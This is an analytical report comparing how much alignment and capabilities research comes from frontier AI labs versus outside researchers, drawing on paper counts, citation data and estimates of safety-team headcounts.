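# Where alignment and capabilities advances originate: frontier labs versus outside researchers

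## What counts as inside, outside and origin

A small number of companies make the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, but the ideas in these models also come from university departments, nonprofits and chip makers. Capabilities research aims to enable models to do more, or to do the same with less computation. Alignment research aims to make them pursue what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not.

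Companies want to protect a commercial lead and governments worry about misuse, so both have reasons to keep AI methods, results and models within a small group. The effect of that secrecy depends on where alignment and capabilities advances originate. If alignment research relies more than capabilities research on people outside the group, a rule that shut them out would slow alignment more, and AI systems would gain power faster than anyone learned to control them. If capabilities research relies more on outsiders, the same rule might do some good.

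*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a common account, in which the foundations of generative AI first appeared in universities and industry now dominates the frontier, with 90 percent of notable models in 2024. This may well be true, but it does little to settle whether advances originate in frontier labs or with outside researchers, because "industry" includes many companies that train no leading model, and an idea may first appear in one place and be made to work in another.

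### How a large language model is made

A language model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers in two phases.

In pretraining, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the model, which predicts each next fragment. Each error shifts the weights slightly towards a better guess. Engineers track the average error, or loss. After pretraining, the model can continue a document plausibly, but it makes a poor assistant.

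Post-training covers everything after that. Developers typically fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores can come from people comparing answers, from another model, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless.

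All of this takes compute, and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of the word. One is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run or experiment. The other is hardware capacity, the number of operations per second that the available chips can perform. The difference affects who can do which research, because testing a better way to split a model across many chips may take very few operations in total but still requires many chips.

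After training a model, a developer can publish its weights so that anyone can download, inspect and modify it. Models released this way, such as Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3, are called open-weight models. Most developers of leading models keep the weights private and sell access through an app or a programming interface (API). Researchers who have the weights can study the model's internal workings and retrain it, while those with only API access can mostly just send it text and read what comes back.

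### Where the line runs

A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or DeepSeek. An outside researcher is anyone else who works on AI, including academics, independents, government scientists, and staff of nonprofits and other companies. Much alignment work happens somewhere other than universities. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) assembled AI safety papers from sources that included Redwood Research and METR, both nonprofits, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Its sources also included Anthropic, Google Research and Meta, so the term "AI safety organisation" can cover frontier labs as well as outsiders.

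The definition is based on capability. Lawmakers have preferred compute, which is easier to check. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But a model below that threshold can still be at the frontier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic now recommends a threshold ten times lower.

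Capability is a less precise criterion than an operation count, and several important companies are borderline cases. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list does not include NVIDIA or any Chinese developer. Studies of research output use their own lists, and their results depend on which companies they include.

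Microsoft could be counted as inside or outside, since it has long sold OpenAI's models and also does a great deal of its own research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers on generative AI from five companies, including Microsoft, with papers from six American universities. The companies wrote 30 percent of the papers and received 60 percent of the citations. Counting Microsoft's 369 papers and 11,973 citations with the universities' lowers the companies' shares to 23 and 54 percent, which leaves them a much smaller majority of citations.

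How NVIDIA is classified makes a bigger difference, at least in capabilities research. Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and marked each as academic or industry. Seven, under a fifth, are academic. The industry entries do not all come from frontier labs. Three of them, including a standard way of splitting each layer's arithmetic across many chips, come from teams at NVIDIA, whose main business is selling the chips. Counting NVIDIA as outside raises the outside share to ten of 36, or 28 percent, and the catalogue includes other companies that could be counted the same way.

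Papers with mixed authorship are harder to classify. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) introduced a step that keeps the numbers passing through a network within a steady range. All three authors worked at the University of Toronto, and Geoffrey Hinton also worked at Google. In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) credited the method to Google and named it among the most frequently adopted innovations in large models. They were ranking companies, so they left out methods with purely academic authorship. Strauss and colleagues use fractional counting, which splits a paper's credit among institutions in proportion to their authors. They assign an author with two employers to whichever one their study tracks. Their method would give Google a third of the credit for layer normalization, while a rule that counted only the first author would give it none.

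Papers with authors from both industry and universities are common. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to halve the memory needed to run a trained model. The first author, Tim Dettmers, was at the University of Washington, and the others were at Meta's research lab, Hugging Face (a company that hosts open models) and universities. Barnett classifies the work as industry. Under fractional counting, Meta's share is a quarter or a half, depending on whether Luke Zettlemoyer, who worked at both Meta and Washington, is counted under Meta.

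Then there is DeepSeek. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, the company developed five itself. Anyone who reserves "frontier lab" for the American firms in the Frontier Model Forum must call those five outside contributions, which is an odd thing to say about a company's work on its own model. Still, DeepSeek really would be an outsider to an American secrecy law. It is better to treat it as a frontier lab, since it trains models near the frontier, and to remember that one country's rules may not reach every lab. (Barnett also warns that developers tend to cite their own organisation's work, so five may flatter DeepSeek.)

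Researchers change jobs, so the employer that counts is the one at the time of the work. The 2012 paper on AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the modern boom in neural networks, had no company affiliation. A journal reprinted it in 2017, after one author, Ilya Sutskever, had joined OpenAI, and the publication database OpenAlex credited it to OpenAI. Cottier and colleagues caught the mistake and removed the paper, which had more than 18,000 citations.

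### Why one method can be both alignment and capabilities research

The two definitions at the start depend on what the work is meant to do, and many methods serve both purposes. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using scores based on people's preferences between answers. Strauss and colleagues count it as alignment, along with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Cottier and colleagues include it in their list of 26 innovations behind the largest language models, alongside the basic network designs. Neither classification is wrong, because a model that follows instructions is closer to what its users intend and is also a more capable product.

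One way to distinguish alignment advances from capabilities advances is to measure their effects. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes judging a method by how much it improves safety relative to general capabilities. By this test, a method clearly helps if it improves safety with little effect on general capabilities, but leaves the balance about the same if it raises both together. *Safetywashing* (2024) applies the same idea to benchmarks and argues that developers should not claim safety progress based on a score that simply rises with general capabilities.

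This test is good in principle, but few papers, particularly older ones, report the numbers it needs, so most work has to be classified by its purpose. That introduces a bias that *Safetywashing* calls safety by association. People tend to label work as safety research by default when it comes from a safety team or a famous safety researcher, while a university group might publish much the same result as ordinary machine learning. Counts that rely on these labels could therefore overstate the alignment output of labs and nonprofits known for safety work and understate everyone else's.

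It seems most reasonable to classify a method as alignment or capabilities research by what its inventors set out to do, and to note any benefit to the other field. RLHF would then count as alignment research that also produced a large capabilities gain. The broader "safety and reliability" category in Strauss and colleagues' data includes policy, privacy and bias research, much of which is not alignment research in the sense used here.

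### Three stages of credit

Credit for originating a method used in a large model can go to the people who first published it, those who demonstrated it at scale, or those who adopted it, and these may be different people.

First publication is the earliest public statement of an idea, and it is often harder to establish than it sounds. Cottier and colleagues tried to find the source of pre-normalization, a change in where the transformer (the network design beneath most current language models) applies layer normalization. NVIDIA's Megatron-LM paper cited two earlier language models, GPT-2 and BERT. The BERT paper did not explicitly mention the technique, and the GPT-2 paper cited a Microsoft computer vision paper that used a different kind of network. Cottier and colleagues settled on a 2019 Facebook paper, the earliest they could find that applied the technique to a transformer. A slightly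 looser definition of "the same idea" would have moved the credit from Facebook to Microsoft. They gave up on finding the source of weight decay, a standard way of keeping a model's weights small, because its origins go back through ridge regression to a 1943 mathematics paper.

Demonstration at scale is the first convincing evidence that an idea works in a large model. Barnett notes that only some papers in the catalogue include large-scale validation, which can take far more compute than the original experiments. Byte-pair encoding, the method that both Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 use to split text into fragments, came from British academics whose experiments took about 9 × 10^18 operations. That is roughly a ten-millionth of California's threshold for a frontier model. The catalogue sometimes has separate entries for an idea and its later confirmation. For example, in 2022 OpenAI published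 a way of training models to fill gaps in the middle of a text, and DeepSeek validated it again in 2024 before using it.

Adoption is the use of a method in training, testing or running a model that a company releases or uses internally. Cottier and colleagues regard it as a better sign of influence than a raw count of inventions, which seems right, since most published ideas are never used. But they had to leave out GPT-4 because OpenAI had not said enough about how it was made, and Barnett could study only open models for the same reason. We therefore have to infer much of what closed labs have adopted. We may overestimate outsiders' influence if the labs rely on secret methods of their own, or underestimate it if they use outsiders' methods without acknowledging them.

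So tracing a method's origin means finding out who published it first, who showed that it works at scale, who adopted it, and what access each step required. Access here means compute, model weights or private data, though a step may require only a laptop and the published literature. The eight histories in later sections, four from capabilities research and four from alignment, address these questions.

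### Ideas in, results and models out

The question about access matters because knowledge crosses the boundary of a frontier lab in both directions, and secrecy could stop either flow.

Outside ideas enter the labs through papers, code and people. Strauss and colleagues found little co-authorship between the companies they studied and universities, but note that academics constantly move into corporate labs and back. Paper counts don't capture this movement, so an idea that a researcher develops at a university and perfects two years later at OpenAI looks like two separate contributions.

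Lab results and models also reach outsiders, through channels that include published papers, open weights, API access and, much more rarely, internal data. Strauss and colleagues list what independent researchers cannot normally get: logs of how people use the models, reports of safety incidents, fine-tuning datasets, and the companies' internal test results. They also found that Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they cite press reports that the company was holding research back to protect its competitive position. Labs have made some moves toward sharing more. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining loss curve in December 2026, a month after OpenAI's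 chief scientist published OpenAI's, and remarked that labs rarely share this kind of data.

One flow can stop while the other continues. A lab that publishes nothing can still read everything outsiders write, but outsiders cannot study how a frontier model behaves if the lab withholds it. Secrecy may therefore cut off some kinds of work and leave others nearly untouched.

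## What counts of papers and citations show

Authors put their employers' names on their papers, so counting papers is the easiest way to measure who contributes to AI research. Counting citations, the references that later papers make to earlier ones, adds a rough measure of influence. In nearly every count, outside researchers write most of the papers, and papers from large companies receive more citations each. The frontier labs' share varies widely between counts. Three labs appear on about a tenth of the safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences, but five companies receive three-fifths of the citations to generative AI papers from a group of leading institutions, and industry as a whole produces nine-tenths of notable new models.

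### Eleven leading institutions

The three-fifths figure comes from Strauss and colleagues, whose data run from January 2020 to March 2025. They searched the OpenAlex database for papers with terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer" in the title or abstract, and kept those with an author at one of the five companies or six universities. OpenAlex leaves out papers that a company publishes only on its own website, and it has nothing from Anthropic, so they collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's research from the companies' sites, for a total of 9,439 papers. The table lists each institution's totals after fractional counting, with Google and DeepMind combined.

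| Institution | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| **Five companies** | **1,527** | **119,845** | **78** |
| Stanford | 828 | 19,701 | 24 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 878 | 17,030 | 19 |
| University of Washington | 433 | 13,010 | 30 |
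| MIT | 607 | 12,276 | 20 |
| UC Berkeley | 421 | 9,705 | 23 |
| New York University | 411 | 7,136 | 17 |
| **Six universities** | **3,578** | **78,858** | **22** |

Google accounts for most of the company total. Without Google, the other four companies have 14 percent of the remaining papers and 39 percent of the remaining citations, which is no longer a majority. OpenAI has fewer than a tenth as many papers as Carnegie Mellon but more citations.

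Fractional counting affects these totals more than one might expect. Suppose a paper with 1,000 citations has four authors, two at OpenAI, one at Stanford and one at a university outside the sample. Under full counting, OpenAI and Stanford each get one paper and 1,000 citations, so the paper is counted twice. Under fractional counting, OpenAI gets half a paper and 500 citations, Stanford gets a quarter of a paper and 250 citations, and the other university's quarter drops out of the totals. This avoids double counting, but it gives an author who ran every experiment the same credit as one who commented on a draft.

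Strauss and colleagues classify 1,178 papers in their sample as safety and reliability research, 795 of them academic and 383 corporate. After fractional counting, the six universities have 438 papers and the companies 255. The other 485 papers' worth of credit, about two-fifths of the total, belongs to co-authors who worked elsewhere. The companies' share is therefore 37 percent if we count only the companies and the six universities, and 22 percent if we count everyone who worked on those papers. Even 22 percent is probably too high for the companies' share of all published safety research, because the sample leaves out any paper with no author at the eleven institutions. None of the eleven is a nonprofit or government body such as Redwood Research, METR or the UK AI Security Institute.

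The companies do even better on citations in safety than in generative AI generally. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more safety citations than any of the six universities, although only Google DeepMind has published more safety papers than any of the universities. In a regression that controlled for topic, Strauss and colleagues found that a company paper still had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most-cited 1 percent.

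Leaving out one paper can change such totals substantially. InstructGPT, the 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback, had about 13,000 citations, and all its authors worked at OpenAI. Strauss and colleagues note that their data seem to contain only an earlier version with no citations attached. Those 13,000 citations are about as many as the University of Washington received for all 433 of its papers. Adding them would raise OpenAI's total by nearly three-quarters and the five companies' share of all citations from 60 to 63 percent.

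### Safety papers at conferences and elsewhere

A much larger count, from 2026, covers all 55,794 papers that the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted from 2019 until just before NeurIPS 2026. A language model read each title and abstract and sorted the papers into AI safety, reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, under AI safety. The number of safety papers rose from nine in 2019 to 999 in 2026, when they made up 8.3 percent of all accepted papers. The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS.

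A second pass searched the papers' full text for the names of safety organisations, labs and funders, and a language model checked each match. Google DeepMind appears as an affiliation on 107 safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, for a total of 232, or 10 percent of the safety papers. The three labs' true share could be lower, because a paper with authors from two labs counts twice, or a little higher, because the search missed an estimated tenth of affiliations. If the missed affiliations were spread evenly, the share would be at most about 11 percent. Including Meta, DeepSeek and the other frontier labs would raise it further.

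The labs have a smaller role when each paper is credited to the organisation that led it. MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with experienced mentors, comes first with 48 papers, followed by Mila, an academic AI institute in Montreal, with 46. Google DeepMind led 42 of its 107 papers, and on the other 65 or so its staff joined a project that someone else led. Part of this gap comes from the counting rules, because a fellowship programme could get the lead credit for an acknowledgement alone, and the classifier credited Mila with leading joint papers more readily than it did the companies. Even so, lab researchers clearly do a good deal of their published safety work as mentors and co-authors.

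Most of the growth comes from researchers outside the labs and dedicated safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to an organisation or funder on the list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable text did. The established safety groups publish more every year, but their share is falling because many other machine-learning researchers have started to work on safety.

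The type of venue also affects the counts. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, leads the conference papers with 657, followed by alignment training with 457. The count includes only nine papers on control, which aims to limit the damage a model could do even if it were misaligned, and five on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the behaviour. Those numbers are far below the amount of work on the two topics, because much of alignment research appears as preprints, reports and blog posts that never go to a conference. Roytburg and Miller (2025) also left out preprints in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, a study of collaboration between the two fields, because preprints had not passed peer review and because authors often post the same paper in both places. These are good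 reasons when the aim is to map co-authorship, but the choice favours university researchers, whose careers depend on conference acceptances, over nonprofits and company teams that can publish a result on their own site.

*Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), uses a much broader count and estimates that researchers released about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023. The three conferences accepted 215 safety papers between 2019 and 2023, fewer than one for every 200 articles in ETO's estimate.

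ETO searched hundreds of millions of articles rather than three conferences, and it deliberately used a very broad definition of safety that covers security and related concerns as well as alignment. The breadth of the search seems to matter more. ETO puts safety at about 2 percent of AI research, while safety papers made up about 1 percent of the three conferences' papers from 2019 to 2023. The broader definition could easily explain this twofold difference in share, but it could not explain the 200-fold difference in the total.

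ETO's ranking also has both a company and universities at the top. Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produce the most safety articles, and Carnegie Mellon ranks first when ETO counts only the highly cited ones. This suggests that companies don't always gain when we count citations instead of papers. ETO defines highly cited papers as the most cited tenth of each year, so an institution ranks well by producing many of them. Strauss and colleagues add up all citations, so a few very famous papers can greatly raise an institution's total.

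### AI research as a whole

Most studies of AI research as a whole end before or around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they cover a period when companies published freely and chatbots earned very little money. An early example is a brief from CSET, a technology and security research centre at Georgetown University. CSET compared leading American companies with universities and found that nearly all the major corporate labs published significantly fewer machine-learning papers than universities did, but that their papers drew significantly more citations. But papers with only university authors had made up a stable majority of each year's 100 most-cited papers since 2010, and the company papers in that group usually had university co-authors.

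*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compares hundreds of thousands of conference papers from 1995 to 2020 by academic, industry and mixed teams. It counts a paper as high-impact if, after five years, it was among the most-cited tenth of papers from its year. Industry papers from 2015 were 74 percent more likely to be high-impact than academic ones. Mixed teams did best, partly because they had more authors, and larger teams tend to attract more citations.

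They also measured novelty by how unusual a combination of sources each paper cites. A paper that combines sources from distant fields scores higher than one that cites only the usual machine-learning literature. Academic teams scored higher than industry teams, even after controls for subfield, team size and seniority. In 2020 the median academic paper scored 2.8 times as high as the median industry paper.

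The novelty score cannot support the conclusion that universities come up with ideas and companies make them famous. Liang and colleagues' example of a highly atypical paper draws on unusual sources to apply a neural network that estimates its own uncertainty to chest X-rays. Their example of a highly cited paper introduced Adam, a method for updating a model's weights during training that became one of the most common in the field. Someone who wants to know where advances originate would care far more about the Adam paper. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that measures built on citations may miss what people ordinarily mean by novelty.

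Industry's share of papers is lower when they are counted by funder instead of by employer. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, searched the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022 for companies. Companies funded 0.6 percent of papers in 1998, 11 percent in 2020 and 9 percent in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, 12 percent of company-funded papers became highly cited, against 4 percent of those with public or nonprofit funding and 2 percent of those with none. Employees have little reason to thank their own company for a grant, so this method will mostly find company money that went to someone else, often a university group. Those papers may have outside authors and still depend on industry.

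Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* has the most recent figures and the widest gap between industry's share of notable models and its share of publications. Its list of notable models comes from the research group Epoch AI, which selects models for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or high citation counts. Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 92 percent. Universities produced one on their own and five with companies. Industry wrote 11.5 percent of AI publications in 2024, compared with 68 percent for universities and 12 percent for government institutions. Of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2024, six came from industry alone, down from 19 for 2022.

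Some of that fall may be temporary or an effect of how Stanford HAI sorts the papers. The list for a recent year changes as citations accumulate. Google alone appears on seven of the top 100 papers for 2024, but the industry category contains only six, so other categories must include joint papers with companies. Still, the fall coincides with a drop in Google DeepMind's publications between 2023 and 2024, and several labs now disclose less about how they train their models.

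### Why the counts disagree

Most of these figures are compatible because they describe different stages of an idea's development. A paper usually introduces an idea or tests it, while a notable model puts many ideas into use at once, as Barnett's catalogue showed. Universities can therefore write two-thirds of the papers while industry builds nine-tenths of the models, and we can't tell from either figure who had the ideas that the models use.

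The comparison group matters almost as much. Industry's 92 percent of notable models includes models from Nvidia, LG and Ant Group, as well as OpenAI and Google. Strauss and colleagues chose six of the strongest AI universities in America, so their outside group excludes nonprofits, government scientists and Tsinghua, the Chinese university that ranks fifth on ETO's list of safety research producers. The conference count includes every paper, wherever its authors worked. Even if both studies defined a safety paper the same way, the labs' share would be much larger in Strauss and colleagues' study than in the conference count.

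The counts also use different definitions of safety research. Strauss and colleagues classify 12 percent of their generative AI papers as safety and reliability research, against 4 percent in the conference count and 2 percent in ETO's. Part of that gap comes from their focus on language models, where worries about safety are greatest, and part from their categories, which include privacy, policy and bias. Roytburg and Miller found 6,442 papers on safety or ethics among 102,329 at twelve conferences, and their keyword test put slightly more of them in ethics alone (2,959) than in safety alone (2,874). Leaving ethics out of the definition would therefore remove nearly half of such a sample. This would probably raise the labs' share, because Strauss and colleagues found that work on ethics and bias is far more prominent in academic than in company research.

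The rule for dividing credit can change a ranking within a single dataset. Google DeepMind comes first if any author counts and third if only the lead organisation does. I wouldn't trust either number alone as a measure of who originated the work, because the first gives a lab full credit for a paper on which one employee gave advice, and the second can give no credit to the person who suggested the idea.

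### What citations reward

A paper can cite earlier work because it builds on that work, but also as a courtesy, to criticize it or to identify a product. Thousands of papers test ChatGPT or compare something with it, and many of them cite an OpenAI paper to identify it. Those citations reflect how widely people use the product, but they are weak evidence that OpenAI was first to think of the methods inside it.

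Famous authors may also attract citations regardless of what they write. Liang and colleagues tested this by grouping teams by their members' average h-index, a score that rises with the number of well-cited papers a researcher has. Teams with industry authors were more likely than academic teams to produce highly cited papers at every h-index level, so the reputation of individual authors cannot fully explain the difference. The company's reputation, computing power, data and engineers might also contribute, but the study's data cannot separate their effects.

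Liang and colleagues found that industry teams favour papers by other industry teams, while academic teams cite both groups more evenly. Gnewuch and Ruas report a similar pattern among industry-funded papers, which also favour newer work over older literature. This could lower universities' citation counts if company researchers build on an academic idea but cite the company paper that made it work at scale.

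Still, a company paper with thousands of citations has almost certainly influenced other researchers, and Strauss and colleagues' regression suggests that topic alone does not explain the citation gap between companies and universities. But they caution that citations do not measure originality, since universities often establish concepts that companies then apply and refine. AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), a summary by the same team, adds that the study does not separate fundamental from applied research. A method that a university invented and a company refined could therefore appear in the data mainly as a company success.

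### Research that labs keep private

Every count so far covers only what people publish, and frontier labs publish selectively. They rarely share research that would help a competitor train a better language model. They have much less reason to hold back alignment research, since publishing it can improve a company's reputation and other labs might benefit from using it. Exceptions include details of safeguards that would help an attacker defeat them. Public counts therefore understate the labs' share of capabilities research, probably by a lot, and their share of alignment research by less.

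The same selection distorts any attempt to infer a lab's priorities from its publications. Suppose a lab produces 100 capabilities results and 20 alignment results in a year, and publishes 10 of the first and 15 of the second. Alignment would be 60 percent of its published work but 17 percent of everything it produced. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) has the same problem. It used a language model to classify the titles of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index. The safety share appeared to be rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic.

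The Anthropic result is doubtful, because the count missed the separate blog where the company's alignment researchers post much of their work. Google DeepMind does a lot of scientific research, which it can publish without helping its rivals build chatbots, and this lowers the safety share of its public output. A lab with no science division could divide its language-model research in the same way and appear much more focused on safety.

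Unpublished work also affects who gets credit for being first. If a lab discovers a training method and keeps it secret, and a university group publishes the same method a year later, every bibliometric study will credit the university. That credit is correct under the definition of first publication used here, and it matters for policy because other developers could learn the method only from the university's paper. But the lab did not need the university's work to develop the method.

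### What the counts can and cannot settle

Paper counts show that a secrecy regime would cut off many people. Outsiders write most published AI research. In safety, they write the large majority of papers at the main conferences and are the main source of recent growth. Citation counts also show that other researchers cite work from a few companies far more than the average university paper.

It is much harder to tell whether alignment depends on outsiders more than capabilities research does. Strauss and colleagues' appendix allows a direct comparison, though its fractional totals are slightly lower than those in the main table. The five companies wrote 255 of the 693 safety papers, or 37 percent, and 1,017 of the other 3,719 generative AI papers, or 27 percent. Taken at face value, these shares mean that cutting off outsiders would do more damage to capabilities research than to safety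 research, because the companies write a larger share of the safety papers.

A modest amount of secrecy could account for that difference. To have 37 percent of the other papers as well, the companies would have needed about 1,573 of them instead of 1,017. If they published all their safety research but held back just over a third of the rest, their true shares would be equal, and if they held back more, the comparison would reverse. A third seems a low guess, given how little the labs reveal about training their best models. Adding the missing nonprofits and government institutes would also reduce the difference, since many of them work mainly on safety.

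Adjustments of this kind cannot be precise, because nobody outside the labs knows how much they leave unpublished. Even a perfect count of papers would not show where a particular method began or what it took to make it work at scale, though the method's history often does.

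## How many people work on each side

Unlike a count of papers, a count of people can include researchers who publish nothing, because they usually have LinkedIn profiles. Most full-time AI safety researchers work outside the frontier labs. Their share is about 85 percent in the most detailed count, and probably between two-thirds and nine-tenths after allowing for that count's errors. Capabilities researchers are harder to count, but a single frontier lab may well employ as many researchers as that count finds in the whole safety field.

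### Six hundred safety researchers

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese listed 67 active organisations that do technical AI safety research and estimated that they had 604 full-time equivalents (two half-time researchers count as one). His estimate for 2022 was about 300, so the field seems to have doubled in three years, though some of the increase comes from the new list including organisations that the old one missed. McAleese counted another 500 or so people in policy, governance and advocacy, who don't do alignment research in the sense used here.

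The frontier labs have 90 of the 604, or 15 percent: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. University groups have about 130, the UK AI Security Institute has 50, and the remaining 330 or so work at nonprofits, start-ups and fellowship programmes. The only Chinese entry on the list is a group of ten at Peking University, so DeepSeek and other Chinese companies are not included.

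McAleese estimated these numbers by looking at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn presence and published research, then making what the post calls "an intuitive guess". The guesses for the labs relied partly on research agendas and publications, so they have some of the same problem as paper counts, because a team that publishes little will look small.

One commenter on the post thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, and another was surprised that the figures for Google DeepMind and Anthropic were so low. McAleese replied that the count covers only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, and that it could be too low for companies that have grown quickly.

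The same is true of universities. An academic who works on technical safety objected that much of the research comes from people whose employers don't call themselves safety organisations. McAleese agreed, and gave the example of a language-model researcher who splits their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. There may be many such researchers, which would help to explain why most of the recent safety papers in the conference count had no link to a known safety organisation, lab or funder.

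Another commenter noticed that McAleese's new estimates for past years were much higher than the old ones. The commenter calculated that if later revisions follow the same pattern, the current total is 50 to 100 percent too low.

### How the labs' share changes

The size of a lab's safety team depends on who is counted. In 2024 Google DeepMind's team thought any figure from 30 to 50 was defensible, not counting people who worked on present-day safety or on resistance to attacks. The team had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by 37 percent in part of 2024. Two more years at that rate would bring it to between 57 and 95 people.

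It has since become harder to decide who counts as a safety researcher. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, write that their team once did much of Google's work on severe risks from frontier models, and that this work is now spread across a huge number of teams. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind* lists seven safety teams there, including one that works on mitigations such as refusal training and banning accounts. A count of only the researchers working on future, more capable systems would leave out most of the mitigations team.

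A reasonable low estimate is McAleese's figure for each lab, except Google DeepMind, which is counted as 40 people. A high estimate is three times McAleese's figure for each lab, or 90 people at Google DeepMind and 120 at Anthropic. The table combines each estimate with McAleese's figure of 514 outsiders and with twice that number.

| Lab safety teams | Lab researchers | Outside researchers | Labs' share |
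|---|---|---|---|
| Low, outsiders as listed | 100 | 514 | 16% |
| High, outsiders as listed | 270 | 514 | 34% |
| Low, outsiders doubled | 100 | 1,028 | 9% |
| High, outsiders doubled | 270 | 1,028 | 21% |

The labs' teams would need to be nearly six times as large as McAleese estimated to make up half the field, and larger still if the list missed anyone outside the labs. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that most safety researchers work outside the labs, at least among people whose main job is research.

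This conclusion is less certain if safety work is defined more broadly. MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that frontier labs have two kinds of safety job. Researchers test new ideas, while implementation staff build those ideas into products and try to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Nobody can study implementation work outside a frontier lab, and the labs mostly fill these jobs with their own engineers. Counting those engineers could raise the labs' share of safety staff well above a third.

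### Newer figures from outside the labs

The UK AI Security Institute now reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in funding a year, so either it has grown or McAleese's figure of 50 was too low. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, gives a total of roughly 100 employees. By either count, the institute is larger than any other outside organisation on McAleese's list. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will receive about $10 million this year.

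The supply of new people is growing much faster than the number of jobs. Fellowship programmes, which also connect outsiders with lab staff, will probably produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, more than three times the number of researchers on McAleese's list. Few graduates can expect a research job in the field straight away. MATS Research found that safety organisations lack senior people to supervise newcomers, so they hire only candidates who need little supervision. The graduates therefore add rather slowly to the number of working researchers, and some will end up at the labs.

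### Researchers on the capabilities side

The labs do not publish how many of their staff do capabilities research, so any estimate has to rely on total headcount and hiring. Pasricha reports in *Pro Weekly* that Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 people in 2023, and OpenAI from 375 to 770. By June 2026 Anthropic had roughly 5,000 employees, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026), which summarizes news about the company's stock-market filing and is not the strongest source.

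Most of those people are not researchers. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that research made up 12 percent of open roles at Anthropic in March 2026 and 7 percent at OpenAI. Sales and related jobs made up 31 percent at Anthropic and 28 percent at OpenAI. If Anthropic's staff had the same mix as its openings, it would have about 600 researchers, nearly the same as McAleese's total for the whole technical safety field in 2025.

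This estimate is rough and probably too low. Job openings show whom a company wants to hire next, and the share of Anthropic's openings in sales had nearly doubled in a year, so researchers should make up a larger share of its existing staff than of its openings. The engineers who keep thousands of chips working together may not be counted under research at all, though a lab can't train a frontier model without them. But the 600 would include Anthropic's own safety researchers. Even if there were 120 of them, as in the high assumption above, about 480 people at one company would be doing other research.

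One commenter on McAleese's post estimated that the capabilities field was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year, compared with 21 percent for technical safety researchers in McAleese's fitted curve. The estimate drew on the number of machine-learning papers and on company headcounts, which include salespeople as well as scientists, so the gap in growth rates could easily be smaller than it looks, or nonexistent.

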